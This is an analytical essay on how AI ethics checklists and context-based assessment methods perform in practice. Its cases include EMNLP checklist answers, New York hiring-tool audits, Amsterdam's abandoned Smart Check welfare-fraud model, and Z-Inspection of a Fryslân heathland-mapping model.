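Jinnath and Zhao classed 44.9% of the explanations for "no" in the conference's main track as poor because they were blank or no more than ten words long. Word count is a crude test of quality. One of the paper's examples, that the researchers used materials under their original licence, has only eight words and seems perfectly clear. The count of blank explanations is more reliable, at 213 of 2,074, or about 10%.

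Many checklists also contained contradictory answers. An author might answer that they had not used or created any data, code or models, and then that they had documented them. The paper's abstract puts the share of contradictory checklists at 6%, but its detailed results put it much higher, at 281 of 1,809 (15.5%) in the main track and 18.1% in Findings, the conference's second track. An online form could prevent these contradictions by hiding questions that no longer apply.

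Authors answered questions about experiments more fully than questions about ethics. Jinnath and Zhao count 53% of authors as dismissing the potential risks of their work. Some of them may have been right, since some research, such as a study of Old Norse grammar, is unlikely to cause harm. Some authors answered "yes" when asked whether their paper discussed risks, but referred readers to a limitations section that covered only technical matters. A reviewer has to read the section to check such an answer, and some authors referred to several sections for a single question.

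Authors may have had an incentive to tick "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, who studied 10,405 submissions with an earlier checklist and found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because careful researchers write better papers and have more to report. But Magnusson and colleagues also found that some authors had given the same answer to every question.

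All of this evidence comes from research papers, not deployed systems. Nobody loses a job because of a careless answer about a paper, and a company that expects a regulator to read its answers might take more care. Still, the results suggest that publishing answers is not enough to ensure they are careful, because the EMNLP authors apparently knew that anyone could read theirs.

### What practitioners report

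Evidence from inside companies is more encouraging, though less firm. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, dating from 2019 to August 2025, of how people in industry work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns.

In the earlier studies, developers often discovered bias by accident or discussed it in what one study called "water cooler conversations". The studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, regular fairness tests and standard documentation. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. Participants in Madaio and colleagues' workshops had asked for these official processes.

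Some organisations in finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely supplied systematic support or staff who knew how to do it. A team can therefore have a fairness item on its checklist and nobody able to complete it properly. Practitioners also struggled to keep documents up to date as models changed, and some feared that documentation would become a compliance exercise.

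Most of this evidence consists of what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some using more than one method. Only two ran controlled experiments. A researcher could, for example, give a checklist to a random half of a company's teams and then compare the products. Without such experiments, it is hard to know whether the new processes make systems fairer or whether the companies that adopt them were already more careful. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI may also be unusually interested in it. One of the better-designed studies in the review avoids part of this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, but a change in attitudes does not show that outcomes improved for the people affected.

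### Bad items, weak enforcement or the checklist itself

The results in New York and at EMNLP may have been disappointing because the items were bad, because enforcement was weak, or because checklists as such cannot do the job. Asking what would have prevented each failure helps separate these explanations.

| Finding | Would better items have prevented it? | Would stricter enforcement have prevented it? |
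|---|---|---|
| Pooled audits that hide an employer's own results | Yes | No, because the rules allow pooling |
| Ratios that ignore applicants of unknown race or sex | Mostly, by requiring a range | No, because the rules allow the omission |
| One problem found where the Comptroller found at least 17 | Probably not | Yes |
| Few employers posting audits | Partly, with a clearer definition of who must | Partly |
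| Blank or contradictory answers at EMNLP | Yes, with a better form | Yes, if reviewers returned them |
| A "yes" on risks that refers to a section on technical limits | Probably not | Only if a reviewer judged the section |

Most of the problems with the New York audits come from bad checklist items. An employer can follow every rule and still publish a ratio that reveals little about its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, many of which would change the items or add new ones. Auditors would measure gaps across the whole range of scores, report results as ranges to allow for missing data, and cover more groups, such as disabled and older applicants. These items would cost more to complete and might lead more employers to decide that the law does not apply to them.

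Weak enforcement explains the failures to follow existing rules. For example, New York's law requires employers to disclose when they first used a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date in 86% of the audits. Good checklist items are not enough either. Ontario hospitals reported almost perfect compliance with a surgical checklist, but nobody had observed whether they complied. But perfect enforcement of New York's current law would mainly have produced more audits with the same flaws, and would not have required any employer to change its software.

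Limited enforcement and the definition of a covered tool both contributed to the low number of published audits. The department could have looked for employers that had posted nothing, but it could not tell from a website whether they were required to post an audit, because the definition depends on how much weight an employer gives to a tool's score. A rule that covered any software used to score applicants would be much easier to enforce.

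The evidence that checklists are inherently limited is weaker, because better wording could remove some of their apparent limits. For example, the item "Report the impact ratio at the cut-off you actually use" can be given to every employer, and each answer will describe that employer's own hiring. But no wording can settle whether a ratio of 0.7 is justified for a particular job, or whether a discussion of risks is any good. Two researchers could both write "Our work poses no risks", one about a program that scans Latin verse and the other about a program that guesses people's ethnicity from their posts. The minimum word count that Jinnath and Zhao recommend would make both researchers write more, but it would still take a reader who understood the work to see that the second answer was wrong.

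Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in companies lack tools and guidelines that fit their products and fields. A company could write separate checklists for hiring, lending and medical software. These would help with risks that recur within a field, but not with risks that depend on the cut-off one employer sets or how one hospital's nurses use the software.

New York and EMNLP both had flawed items and little checking, so neither is a good test of how much a checklist can achieve. A better test would be an organisation that chose its fairness measures carefully, had the staff and data to apply them, and was prepared to abandon the system if the results were bad.

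## A welfare system that passed its checks: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam came close to being that organisation. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city considered its fairness measure carefully, completed several impact assessments, and tested both the model and its caseworkers for bias. It abandoned the project in November 2023 after a disappointing live trial.

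Amsterdam had reason to be careful. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes an earlier scandal over childcare benefits. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

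### The job the model was given

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

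Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first reading, flag fewer people and flag a larger share of them correctly. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year. People who receive too much welfare may have to pay it back, so the city also hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They also chose a type of model that lets people trace each score to the characteristics behind it.

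The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' technical account of the journalists' analysis, the city admitted that its staff had used subjective judgement in labelling cases as worth investigating. If staff had been too quick to suspect migrants, the model could learn to flag migrants too readily. The training cases also didn't represent the people the model would screen, because more than half were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people on welfare.

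### Choosing a measure and completing the checks

The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of each group. This "false positive share" differs from the false positive rate because it divides the wrong flags by everyone in the group. The choice mattered, as the first model's results show:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
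| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the second measure and against non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city rejected the second measure because it mainly measures how efficient the predictions are. Officials were more concerned about the harm of a needless investigation and wanted to spread that burden evenly.

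This was a sensible way to choose, but the measure can be equal across groups even when applicants with nothing wrong face unequal chances of being flagged. The figures in the table imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, which would have met the city's criterion exactly. An applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 35% chance of a flag if non-Dutch and 26% if Dutch, because such applicants made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

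*Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, lists the city's other checks as a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment and an ethical guide. Staff had training and written instructions to stop them trusting the model too much. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, adds that the application form told people that an algorithm was used and that they could opt out, though nobody did. Staff who received a flagged application worked through a six-question flow chart before deciding whether to take it further.

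The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission (whose vice-chair is the legal scholar Çapkurt) and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council told the city to stop. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented them.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also opposed the project, though he told the journalists, "The city has used all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit."

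### Bias that changed direction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. These differences could arise even though nationality was not an input, because other characteristics can be related to it.

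The team then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western applicants and errors, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

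| Stage | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model in tests | Almost no difference | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Reweighting also widened an existing gap: full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The city had not checked whether applicants had children. The difference between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong also grew, as one would expect given the conflict between fairness measures.

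The live pilot ran from April to August 2023, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The model screened 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). It was again biased, this time against Dutch applicants and women, whom caseworkers had also wrongly flagged more often.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the cut-off score too low, which would have been easy to fix. This would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction.

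Chance may partly explain the gap between women and men. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap by nationality, which Lighthouse Reports calls substantial.

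Another possibility is that the measurement was biased. A flag counted as wrong when staff decided that the application did not need investigating. If staff were quicker to see a problem in a non-Dutch applicant's file, more of the mistaken flags in that group would be counted as correct, and the model would seem harder on Dutch applicants than it was.

Accounts of the model's accuracy also conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. According to Çapkurt, the city's final evaluation concluded that the model selected such applications more effectively than staff did, and openresearch.amsterdam reports that false positives fell. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison of the two on the same applications.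 The pilot therefore provides little evidence for the 20% improvement found in the earlier tests.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project that November because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". The elected city council agreed the following April. Çapkurt rightly objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and argues that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce it. If the city had set a maximum gap before the pilot and tested it on enough applications, it would have had a better reason to stop or to continue.

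### The objection that no bias test could answer

The Participation Council objected that some of the characteristics, such as age, were discriminatory. It also thought that the city was using too much personal data to find a small number of problems, and that nobody had democratic control over the algorithm.

The city responded to the first by removing age and some other characteristics. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But the council mainly argued that the scheme should not exist. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, it wrote, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate".

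At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent. Even a perfect model, which would have flagged only those 47, would have used the personal data of about 1,535 other people to check whether they were suspicious. The council thought that finding so few cases did not justify this.

A bias test cannot settle whether the council was right, because it checks whether a burden falls equally on different groups, not whether the burden is justified. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant at home. Because that policy selected everyone, it would have passed tests of equal selection rates and equal false positive rates between men and women, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, while intruding on far more people than Smart Check did.

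In 2020, a court in The Hague had already rejected SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, on similar grounds. It found the system's legal basis incompatible with the right to private life because, as Çapkurt explains, the law did not strike a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion. In *Automating Suspicion* (2026), Amnesty International argues that risk profiling also threatens the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial. Amnesty wants governments to ban such algorithms and public bodies to stop using them in the meantime, according to van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*.

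The 3% figure is inconclusive too, because it covers only fraud. Smart Check was looking for significant errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud and include honest mistakes that could leave someone in debt. Caseworkers were also already reading every application, so abandoning the algorithm would not have spared the other 97% from scrutiny.

In the Algorithm Register, the city made its own argument about proportionality, which was that a more accurate model would mean fewer needless investigations. It was comparing Smart Check with the caseworkers, while the council was asking whether so little fraud justified profiling everyone. Both questions are reasonable, and a full test of proportionality would consider them together. But the city's argument, unlike the council's, depended on the model being more accurate in practice, which the pilot did not clearly show.

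The council's third objection, which also wasn't about error rates, concerned its own role in the decision. Its elected members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. She thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified.

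### What stopping achieved

Amsterdam's approach looks better if the pilot is counted as one of the checks. The bias test exposed the first model's bias before the model affected anyone. When the reweighted model did badly on real applications, the city measured the problem, stopped within months and let journalists examine the results. This was a success compared with the childcare scandal, in which wrongful accusations went on for six years.

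The pilot used real applications, so it was not harmless. But before any home visit, a member of staff decided whether the flagged application deserved investigation, and different employees made the final decision on benefits. Some wrong flags will have ended at that first check. Çapkurt could not establish whether people ever learned why they had been flagged. If they didn't, it would have been hard for them to challenge a mistake.

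Stopping Smart Check also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that this was "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. The Pulitzer Center reported in 2025 that the city had promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but repeatedly postponed it.

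Similar problems have occurred outside Amsterdam. In *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, Gore-Langton (2026) reports that an internal analysis at UWV, a national benefits agency, found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The board had had the analysis since December 2025.

It would be unfair to reject a model for a bias that the city tolerates in its staff. But equal bias would not have been a good reason to keep Smart Check, because the city had justified it by promising to do better than the caseworkers. The people who opposed Smart Check did not defend the old process either. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said that the council had always considered that process discriminatory. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled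 to welfare but had not applied.

### How much one case can prove

Smart Check is good evidence that a system can pass careful checks before launch and still disappoint in use. The checks were still useful, because the city found the bias in both versions of the model by comparing numbers against a measure it had chosen beforehand, as a good checklist item requires. It would have been a mistake to treat the favourable test results as final.

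The city used contextual judgement as well as a checklist. It chose its fairness measure by considering what a wrong flag does to an applicant, carried out a human rights assessment and consulted the people affected. But the process had no point at which opposition to building the system could prevail. The Participation Council could only advise, and the city took the advice that improved the model but set aside the advice to stop.

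The council opposed the project 20 months before the city gave up, but this does not show that its judgement was better than the city's. The pilot's results, good or bad, could not settle whether the scheme was disproportionate. Van der Vliet said that the council had distrusted Smart Check from the start, and the project's manager doubted that the council would ever have agreed. A body that opposes every such system will be right about the ones that fail, so to judge the council's foresight, one would also need to know how often it opposed systems that would have helped people.

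Few other cases can be compared with Amsterdam's, because independent evaluations of working public-sector systems remain scarce, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes. The detail available about Amsterdam is also unusual, since the journalists could study its system only with the city's help. A less careful city might have had worse results and no reason to share them. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law kept Amsterdam from sharing applicants' data, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. It could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

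## Assessment that starts from purpose and setting

Amsterdam thought carefully about which fairness measure suited its welfare model, but it had no agreed way to decide whether the model should exist. Several methods help assessors work out what a principle requires of one system in one setting. They differ in whom they involve and in how they reach a verdict when two values conflict. Philosophers have long argued about how far general principles can determine what a particular case requires.

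### Settled cases and general principles

Casuistry is moral reasoning from settled cases to new ones. The ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), drawing partly on their work in the 1970s with an American commission on research involving human subjects. The commission's members often agreed about what to do in a particular case but gave different reasons for it.

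Suppose the city with the benefits model wants to delay each flagged household's payment for three days while a caseworker checks it. Most people would accept a phone call offering help with the paperwork, but would object if the city stopped payments for months without explanation. The three-day delay is closer to the phone call if the city explains it and the household can reach someone with the power to release the money, but closer to the long stoppage if the household's rent is due the next day.

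When values conflict, the assessor follows the nearest settled case. This works badly if there are few settled cases or people disagree about which is nearest, and new uses of AI often have both problems. Settled opinion can also be wrong. In 2006, for example, an assessor in Amsterdam might have treated home visits to every welfare applicant as a settled case of acceptable practice.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), arguing that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. In one of his examples, borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. Similarly, a record of applicants' ethnicity counts in favour of a hiring system if auditors use it to look for discrimination, but against the system if recruiters see it before they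 choose. If Dancy is right, a longer checklist would not help, because its author cannot know in advance which way each item will count. The assessor would have to judge the case as a whole, which would leave outsiders with little to check.

One reply is that people can make principles more specific without abandoning them. The philosopher Henry Richardson argued in 1990 that people can resolve many conflicts by specifying in a principle who should do what, when and how. For example, "return what you borrow" becomes "return what you borrow to its rightful owner". The hiring rule becomes "keep data on ethnicity where auditors can use it and recruiters cannot see it", which could go onto a checklist.

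Dancy's supporters can answer that the new version will always fail in some other case. In Plato's example, the rightful owner of a weapon has gone mad and wants it back. But a city only needs a rule that handles the cases it is likely to meet, and staff who notice when they meet a different one. Richardson's approach also leaves a choice, because people can usually make a principle more specific in several ways. He would pick the version that best fits their other commitments, but reasonable people can have different commitments.

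### From a worry to evidence

Context specification is a way to make a principle specific to one workplace. Holmes and colleagues divide it into inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. The inputs are facts about the setting: who has a stake in the system, what it is for, how else people might use it, which rules apply, and what documents and logs exist.

The first activity is elicitation, in which evaluators collect people's concerns through interviews, workshops, surveys and documents. Written policies describe how hiring is supposed to work, but evaluators usually have to ask staff in person to learn about the shortcuts and the time pressure. The evaluators then group the concerns and define a construct for each group. Finally, they describe how the system could plausibly produce each effect (Holmes and colleagues call this a linking mechanism) and list observable signs.

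The rail operator in their hiring example has 1,000 employees and needs controllers across 20 regions. The job is critical to safety and attracts many applicants. The software would rank the applicants, and staff could ask a chatbot about them. The people consulted raise four concerns, which lead to the constructs of productivity, over-reliance, accountability, and fairness and equity. One concern is "Is the tool shifting liability to our frontline workers?"

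Holmes and colleagues only connect this question to accountability, but their sample of the final document, the context brief, includes relevant mechanisms and evidence. The table uses these to continue the chain, with a definition and some extra evidence added to fit the question.

| Step | The liability question |
|---|---|
| Construct | Accountability, defined here as whether the people who answer for a bad hire had the time, information and authority to prevent it |
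| Linking mechanism | Screeners are short of time and cannot see how the software works, so they accept its top-ranked applicants, but the shortlist still counts as their decision |
| Evidence in the sample brief | How often screeners overrule the ranking and in which direction, whether anyone records this, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application |
| Further evidence | Whom the operator questioned after past bad hires, and what its contract with the software company says about errors |

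Suppose the evaluators find that screeners have two minutes per application and overrule 1% of rankings. They also find that the operator investigated four bad hires last year and questioned the screener each time, but never the manager who set the two-minute target or the company that sold the software. This would be good evidence that liability had shifted to frontline staff, and no test of the software alone could have produced it. Such a test could answer other questions, such as whether an applicant's rank changes when evaluators change only the name. The context brief separates these two kinds of evidence, so the operator can see early which questions require someone to watch people at work.

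The example is an illustration, not a field trial. Holmes and colleagues want others to try the process in real organisations, where documents may be out of date and staff may not want to discuss who gets the blame. Nobody yet knows whether two teams of evaluators would produce similar briefs for the same employer.

The process also does not determine whether the software should be used. Suppose it saves 40 hours of work a week because screeners accept rankings they have no time to check. The brief would list productivity and accountability, with evidence for each, but would not rank them. The operator's managers, who benefit if liability stays with the screeners, would decide whether to go ahead.

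### A team of outside experts

In Z-Inspection, a team from several disciplines assesses an AI system together with the organisation responsible for it. The process began when computer scientists tried to apply the EU's ethics guidelines to a real AI system and found they could judge its technical properties but not the field it was used in or the ethical problems it raised. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) draws on five assessments, four of them in health care.

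The assessors found ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list, useful for choosing areas to examine but often irrelevant to the devices they were assessing. For example, many of its questions about robustness concern cyberattacks, but the devices had no internet connection.

The process starts with a set-up phase, in which the team and the system's owner agree on what the assessment covers and who will see the results. Vetter and colleagues recommend a team of 10 to 20, including specialists in the field, technical experts, lawyers, ethicists and people who use the system. They exclude outside vendors from the team because a company that sells the system has an interest in the outcome.

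The team then works through scenarios of use, which describe who will use the system, on whom, what they expect from it and what could go wrong. The owner explains the system in workshops. *To explain or not to explain?* reports four workshops, with 8 to 29 participants, for software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The team asks for evidence behind each claim, because Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control how a system's effects on people were described.

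Next, the experts split into groups by background and write separate reports, so that the lawyers don't simply adopt the engineers' view of the problem. A list of common tensions, such as accuracy versus fairness or convenience versus dignity, helps people without training in ethics explain why a technical fault matters.

The team connects its findings to the EU's seven requirements only after this. One assessment concerned a system that scored lung damage in COVID-19 patients. Its scores were difficult to trace back to features of the image, and the team recorded this as a problem of human oversight, robustness and transparency. Leaving the requirements until later lets a radiologist describe a problem in her own words without first deciding which principle it belongs to. But in the same assessment, more than 40 experts found over 50 problems, and different groups put similar problems under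 very different requirements. Vetter and colleagues see this variety as a strength, but it also means that readers should not conclude much from the number of problems listed under each requirement.

When values conflict, the team decides by consensus which of three kinds of conflict it faces. In a false dilemma, some option satisfies both values, and the team recommends it. A dilemma in practice comes from present limits, such as too little data, so the team recommends ways to reduce those limits. In a true dilemma, no option fully respects both values, so the team advises the owner to be open about which trade-off it is making and why.

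The owner therefore decides the hardest conflicts and can ignore the rest of the advice too. Vetter and colleagues compare their role to that of scientific peer reviewers, but a Z-Inspection team cannot keep a system out of use the way a journal can refuse to publish a paper. The process depends on owners asking for an assessment, handing over unflattering information and acting on the advice.

### Mapping heathland in Fryslân

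The Dutch province of Fryslân was such an owner. It had commissioned a model that uses satellite images to map the spread of grass over heathland, a sign of nitrogen pollution. Ecologists map the same land on foot only about once a decade, and the province wanted to check it more often.

The assessment ran from May 2022 to January 2023. *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024) describes how technical, ecological and ethical groups worked in parallel and met regularly. Provincial and national officials took part alongside academics. The company that built the model answered technical questions but was not on the team. The ethical group also used a Dutch rights impact assessment.

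According to Interoperable Europe's *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, an EU account of the project, the model was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for maps made by people. The technical group still judged it unready for use. The training data came from hand-picked areas near moorland, so the model might fail elsewhere. Ecologists had no clear way to report its mistakes, and nobody had decided how to monitor its performance.

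The evaluation also used a generous measure of success. The model sorts land into six bands of grass cover, from 0% to 70–100%, but the developers counted the model and an ecologist as agreeing whenever both put the cover on the same side of 50%. For example, they counted it as a match if the model found no grass where the ecologist had found 20–40%. Ecologists confirmed that the model almost always recognised land that was clearly healthy or clearly degraded, but the technical group could not say how reliable it was on land between these extremes, where a manager might still have time to act.

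The groups sometimes answered each other's questions. The ethical group needed to know whether the images could invade anyone's privacy, and the technical group established that each pixel covered at least ten metres, too coarse to identify a person. The effect on farmers was harder to assess, because the province might use the maps to justify stricter rules on nitrogen but had not fully settled how it would use them. The team assessed the model for monitoring nature only, so a favourable verdict would not have covered the use that farmers had most reason to fear. The team also warned that decisions about individuals, such as permits for businesses, would need special consideration.

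The assessment had some effect. When Boonstra and colleagues wrote their report, policymakers in the province were not using the model, partly because of the team's concerns and partly because the project was experimental. By then, the province had published clearer measures of success and a document explaining how well the model works, and had tested the model on places and years outside the training data. In June 2024, the Algorithm Register's *Heathgrass Monitor* entry still listed the system as "in development".

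A good general checklist could have prompted all of these improvements. It would have been less likely to expose the problem with the 50% line, because seeing that takes someone who understands both the scoring and the heath. The evidence for the method is also limited because the people who carried out the assessment wrote the report on it. Fryslân was an easy case in one respect. The model used no personal data and the owner wanted advice, so the team never had to tell an unwilling organisation to give up something valuable.

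Boonstra and colleagues say that organisations often ask for "one complete checklist" to assure them that their system is reliable and legal. They think governments should instead be guided by public values and fundamental rights. But they recommend the full process mainly for high-risk systems, because it takes a lot of time.

### A contextual test for privacy

Z-Inspection teams can apply their process to any value, while the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a more exact test for privacy alone. Her theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 article and in *Privacy in Context* (2010), defines privacy as the flow of information in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy. For example, patients tell doctors things they would not tell an employer, and doctors can pass some of this information on to specialists without violating the patients' privacy.

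An assessor describes an information flow by specifying five parameters: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it is passed on (the "transmission principle"). Suppose a woman who claims benefits has depression, and her doctor's practice sends the diagnosis to the benefits office in one of two ways.

| Parameter | A letter she asked for | An automatic transfer |
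|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | Her doctor's practice | Her doctor's practice |
| Recipient | The benefits office | The benefits office |
| Type of information | A diagnosis of depression | A diagnosis of depression |
| Transmission principle | She asks the practice to send it in support of her claim | The practice sends it without asking her, so that a model can score her claim |

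The checklist question "Does the benefits office receive medical data?" would get the same answer for both flows. They differ only in the last row, but the transfer breaks the norm that doctors share a diagnosis only with the patient's agreement, which the letter respects.

Breaking a norm creates a presumption against the new flow, which the assessor then tests. Nissenbaum asks the assessor to consider how the flow affects people's interests, freedom and power, and then whether it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did. Some flows pass this test. For example, doctors in many countries must report certain infectious diseases to the authorities whether or not the patient agrees, which protects other people's health. The automatic transfer probably fails, because patients who expect the benefits office to read their records may stop telling their doctors about their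 symptoms.

The existing norm therefore stands unless the new flow serves the setting better. This rule is more definite than anything in context specification or Z-Inspection, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the flow. One objection is that it favours custom, which can be bad. For example, doctors once commonly told the family about a cancer and hid it from the patient. Nissenbaum's second stage allows an assessor to reject such a norm, but the decision then depends mostly on the assessor's view of what medicine is for.

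The choice of setting can also change the answer. The benefits office might say that the transfer belongs to the welfare system, where officials routinely check what claimants tell them. An assessor could reply that the patient disclosed her illness in a doctor's surgery and had no reason to expect the welfare system's rules to apply there. A city could describe both flows to residents, changing one parameter at a time, and ask which they find acceptable. Residents would find this easier to answer than whether they value privacy. But if customers' privacy really does conflict with fairness between them, a lender cannot use the theory to decide whether to collect data on ethnicity to test for discrimination.

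### Eleven values in a circle

Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, concentrate on conflicts between values. They arrange eleven values in a circle, with related values side by side and competing groups opposite each other:

| Group | Opposite group |
|---|---|
| Privacy, security, performance | Transparency, explainability |
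| Public interest, fairness, non-discrimination | Contestability, human control, human agency |

The idea comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged basic human values in the same way. Assessors choose the values that matter for their system, then criteria for each value, then signs that each criterion is met. The signs can be numbers such as error rates, practices such as a way to record disagreement with a decision, or documents such as a consent form.

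The framework's main addition is a plan for who needs to understand what. Yurrita and colleagues distinguish developers, auditors, experts in the field and the people the system makes decisions about. In their hypothetical example, a team builds a model that uses medical and family history to accept or refuse life insurance applications. The team cares about explainability and privacy, which are on opposite sides of the circle. Some methods explain a decision by comparing the applicant with people in the training data, which could reveal those people's medical details.

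Before the groups discuss this conflict, each gets information in a form it can use. Developers and auditors can examine how an applicant's data would have to change for the model to accept the applicant. Applicants get plain answers to questions such as "Why?" and "Why not?", and a dashboard that shows how the company uses their data. Yurrita and colleagues also looked for existing tools to explain each value to each group. They found many that help specialists examine fairness but far fewer that explain it to the people being judged. A city that wanted residents to discuss its benefits model would have had to make its own materials.

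The circle can warn a team about some conflicts early, but it misses others. Privacy and fairness conflict for the lender that holds no data on ethnicity, yet the circle does not show them as opposites. It also cannot show conflicts within a single value. Yurrita and colleagues list eight definitions of fairness under one heading, and some of them conflict. They leave out accountability because they regard it as a matter of governance rather than a property of the system, so the rail workers' question about liability would have no place on the circle.

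When values conflict, the groups negotiate. Yurrita and colleagues provide no rule for ending the negotiation and accept that clear information alone does not resolve a trade-off. If the insurer wants detailed explanations and former customers object to the use of their records, somebody still has to decide, and without a rule it will probably be the insurer. The framework was also untested when they published it.

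### Who speaks for the people affected

The three general methods give affected people different roles. They are a source of concerns in context specification, can be team members in Z-Inspection, and are a party to the negotiation in the value-based framework. In practice, assessors using any of these methods can easily leave them out.

In the rail example, Holmes and colleagues count job applicants among the people affected, but the interviews they describe are with recruitment staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. The sample context brief lists screeners, a hiring manager and someone from operations as the stakeholders, but no applicant. An applicant might have raised a concern that none of these people would, such as whether anyone reads the applications at the bottom of the ranking.

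Holmes and colleagues allow evaluators to use language models as a light substitute for people they cannot easily reach. A model could suggest interview topics, but Holmes and colleagues accept that it usually cannot supply what people know from experience. If the model replaces the interview, applicants also have no reason to think that the evaluators considered their side.

Z-Inspection has a similar gap. Vetter and colleagues list representatives of affected people among the roles a team requires, and say that patient representatives filled this role in health care. Yet their example of an efficient team has 15 members and no such representative, and they later write that future health care assessments would benefit from including patients. Most of the people who wrote the Fryslân report were officials and academics, and none was listed as a farmer or as speaking for farmers.

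Money may be part of the reason. Z-Inspection's experts volunteer their time, which is easier for a professor whose university counts the work as research than for a benefit claimant who would lose a day's wages. An organisation that wants claimants on the team should pay them.

The organisation also has to choose who will represent the people affected. A spokesperson for a patients' association may know the issues well but have little in common with a patient who has never heard of the association. Interviews with 30 people would reveal more varied experiences, but none of the 30 would help decide which problems matter. An organisation could interview widely and also give two or three seats to people who can insist that the team deals with the problems raised in the interviews.

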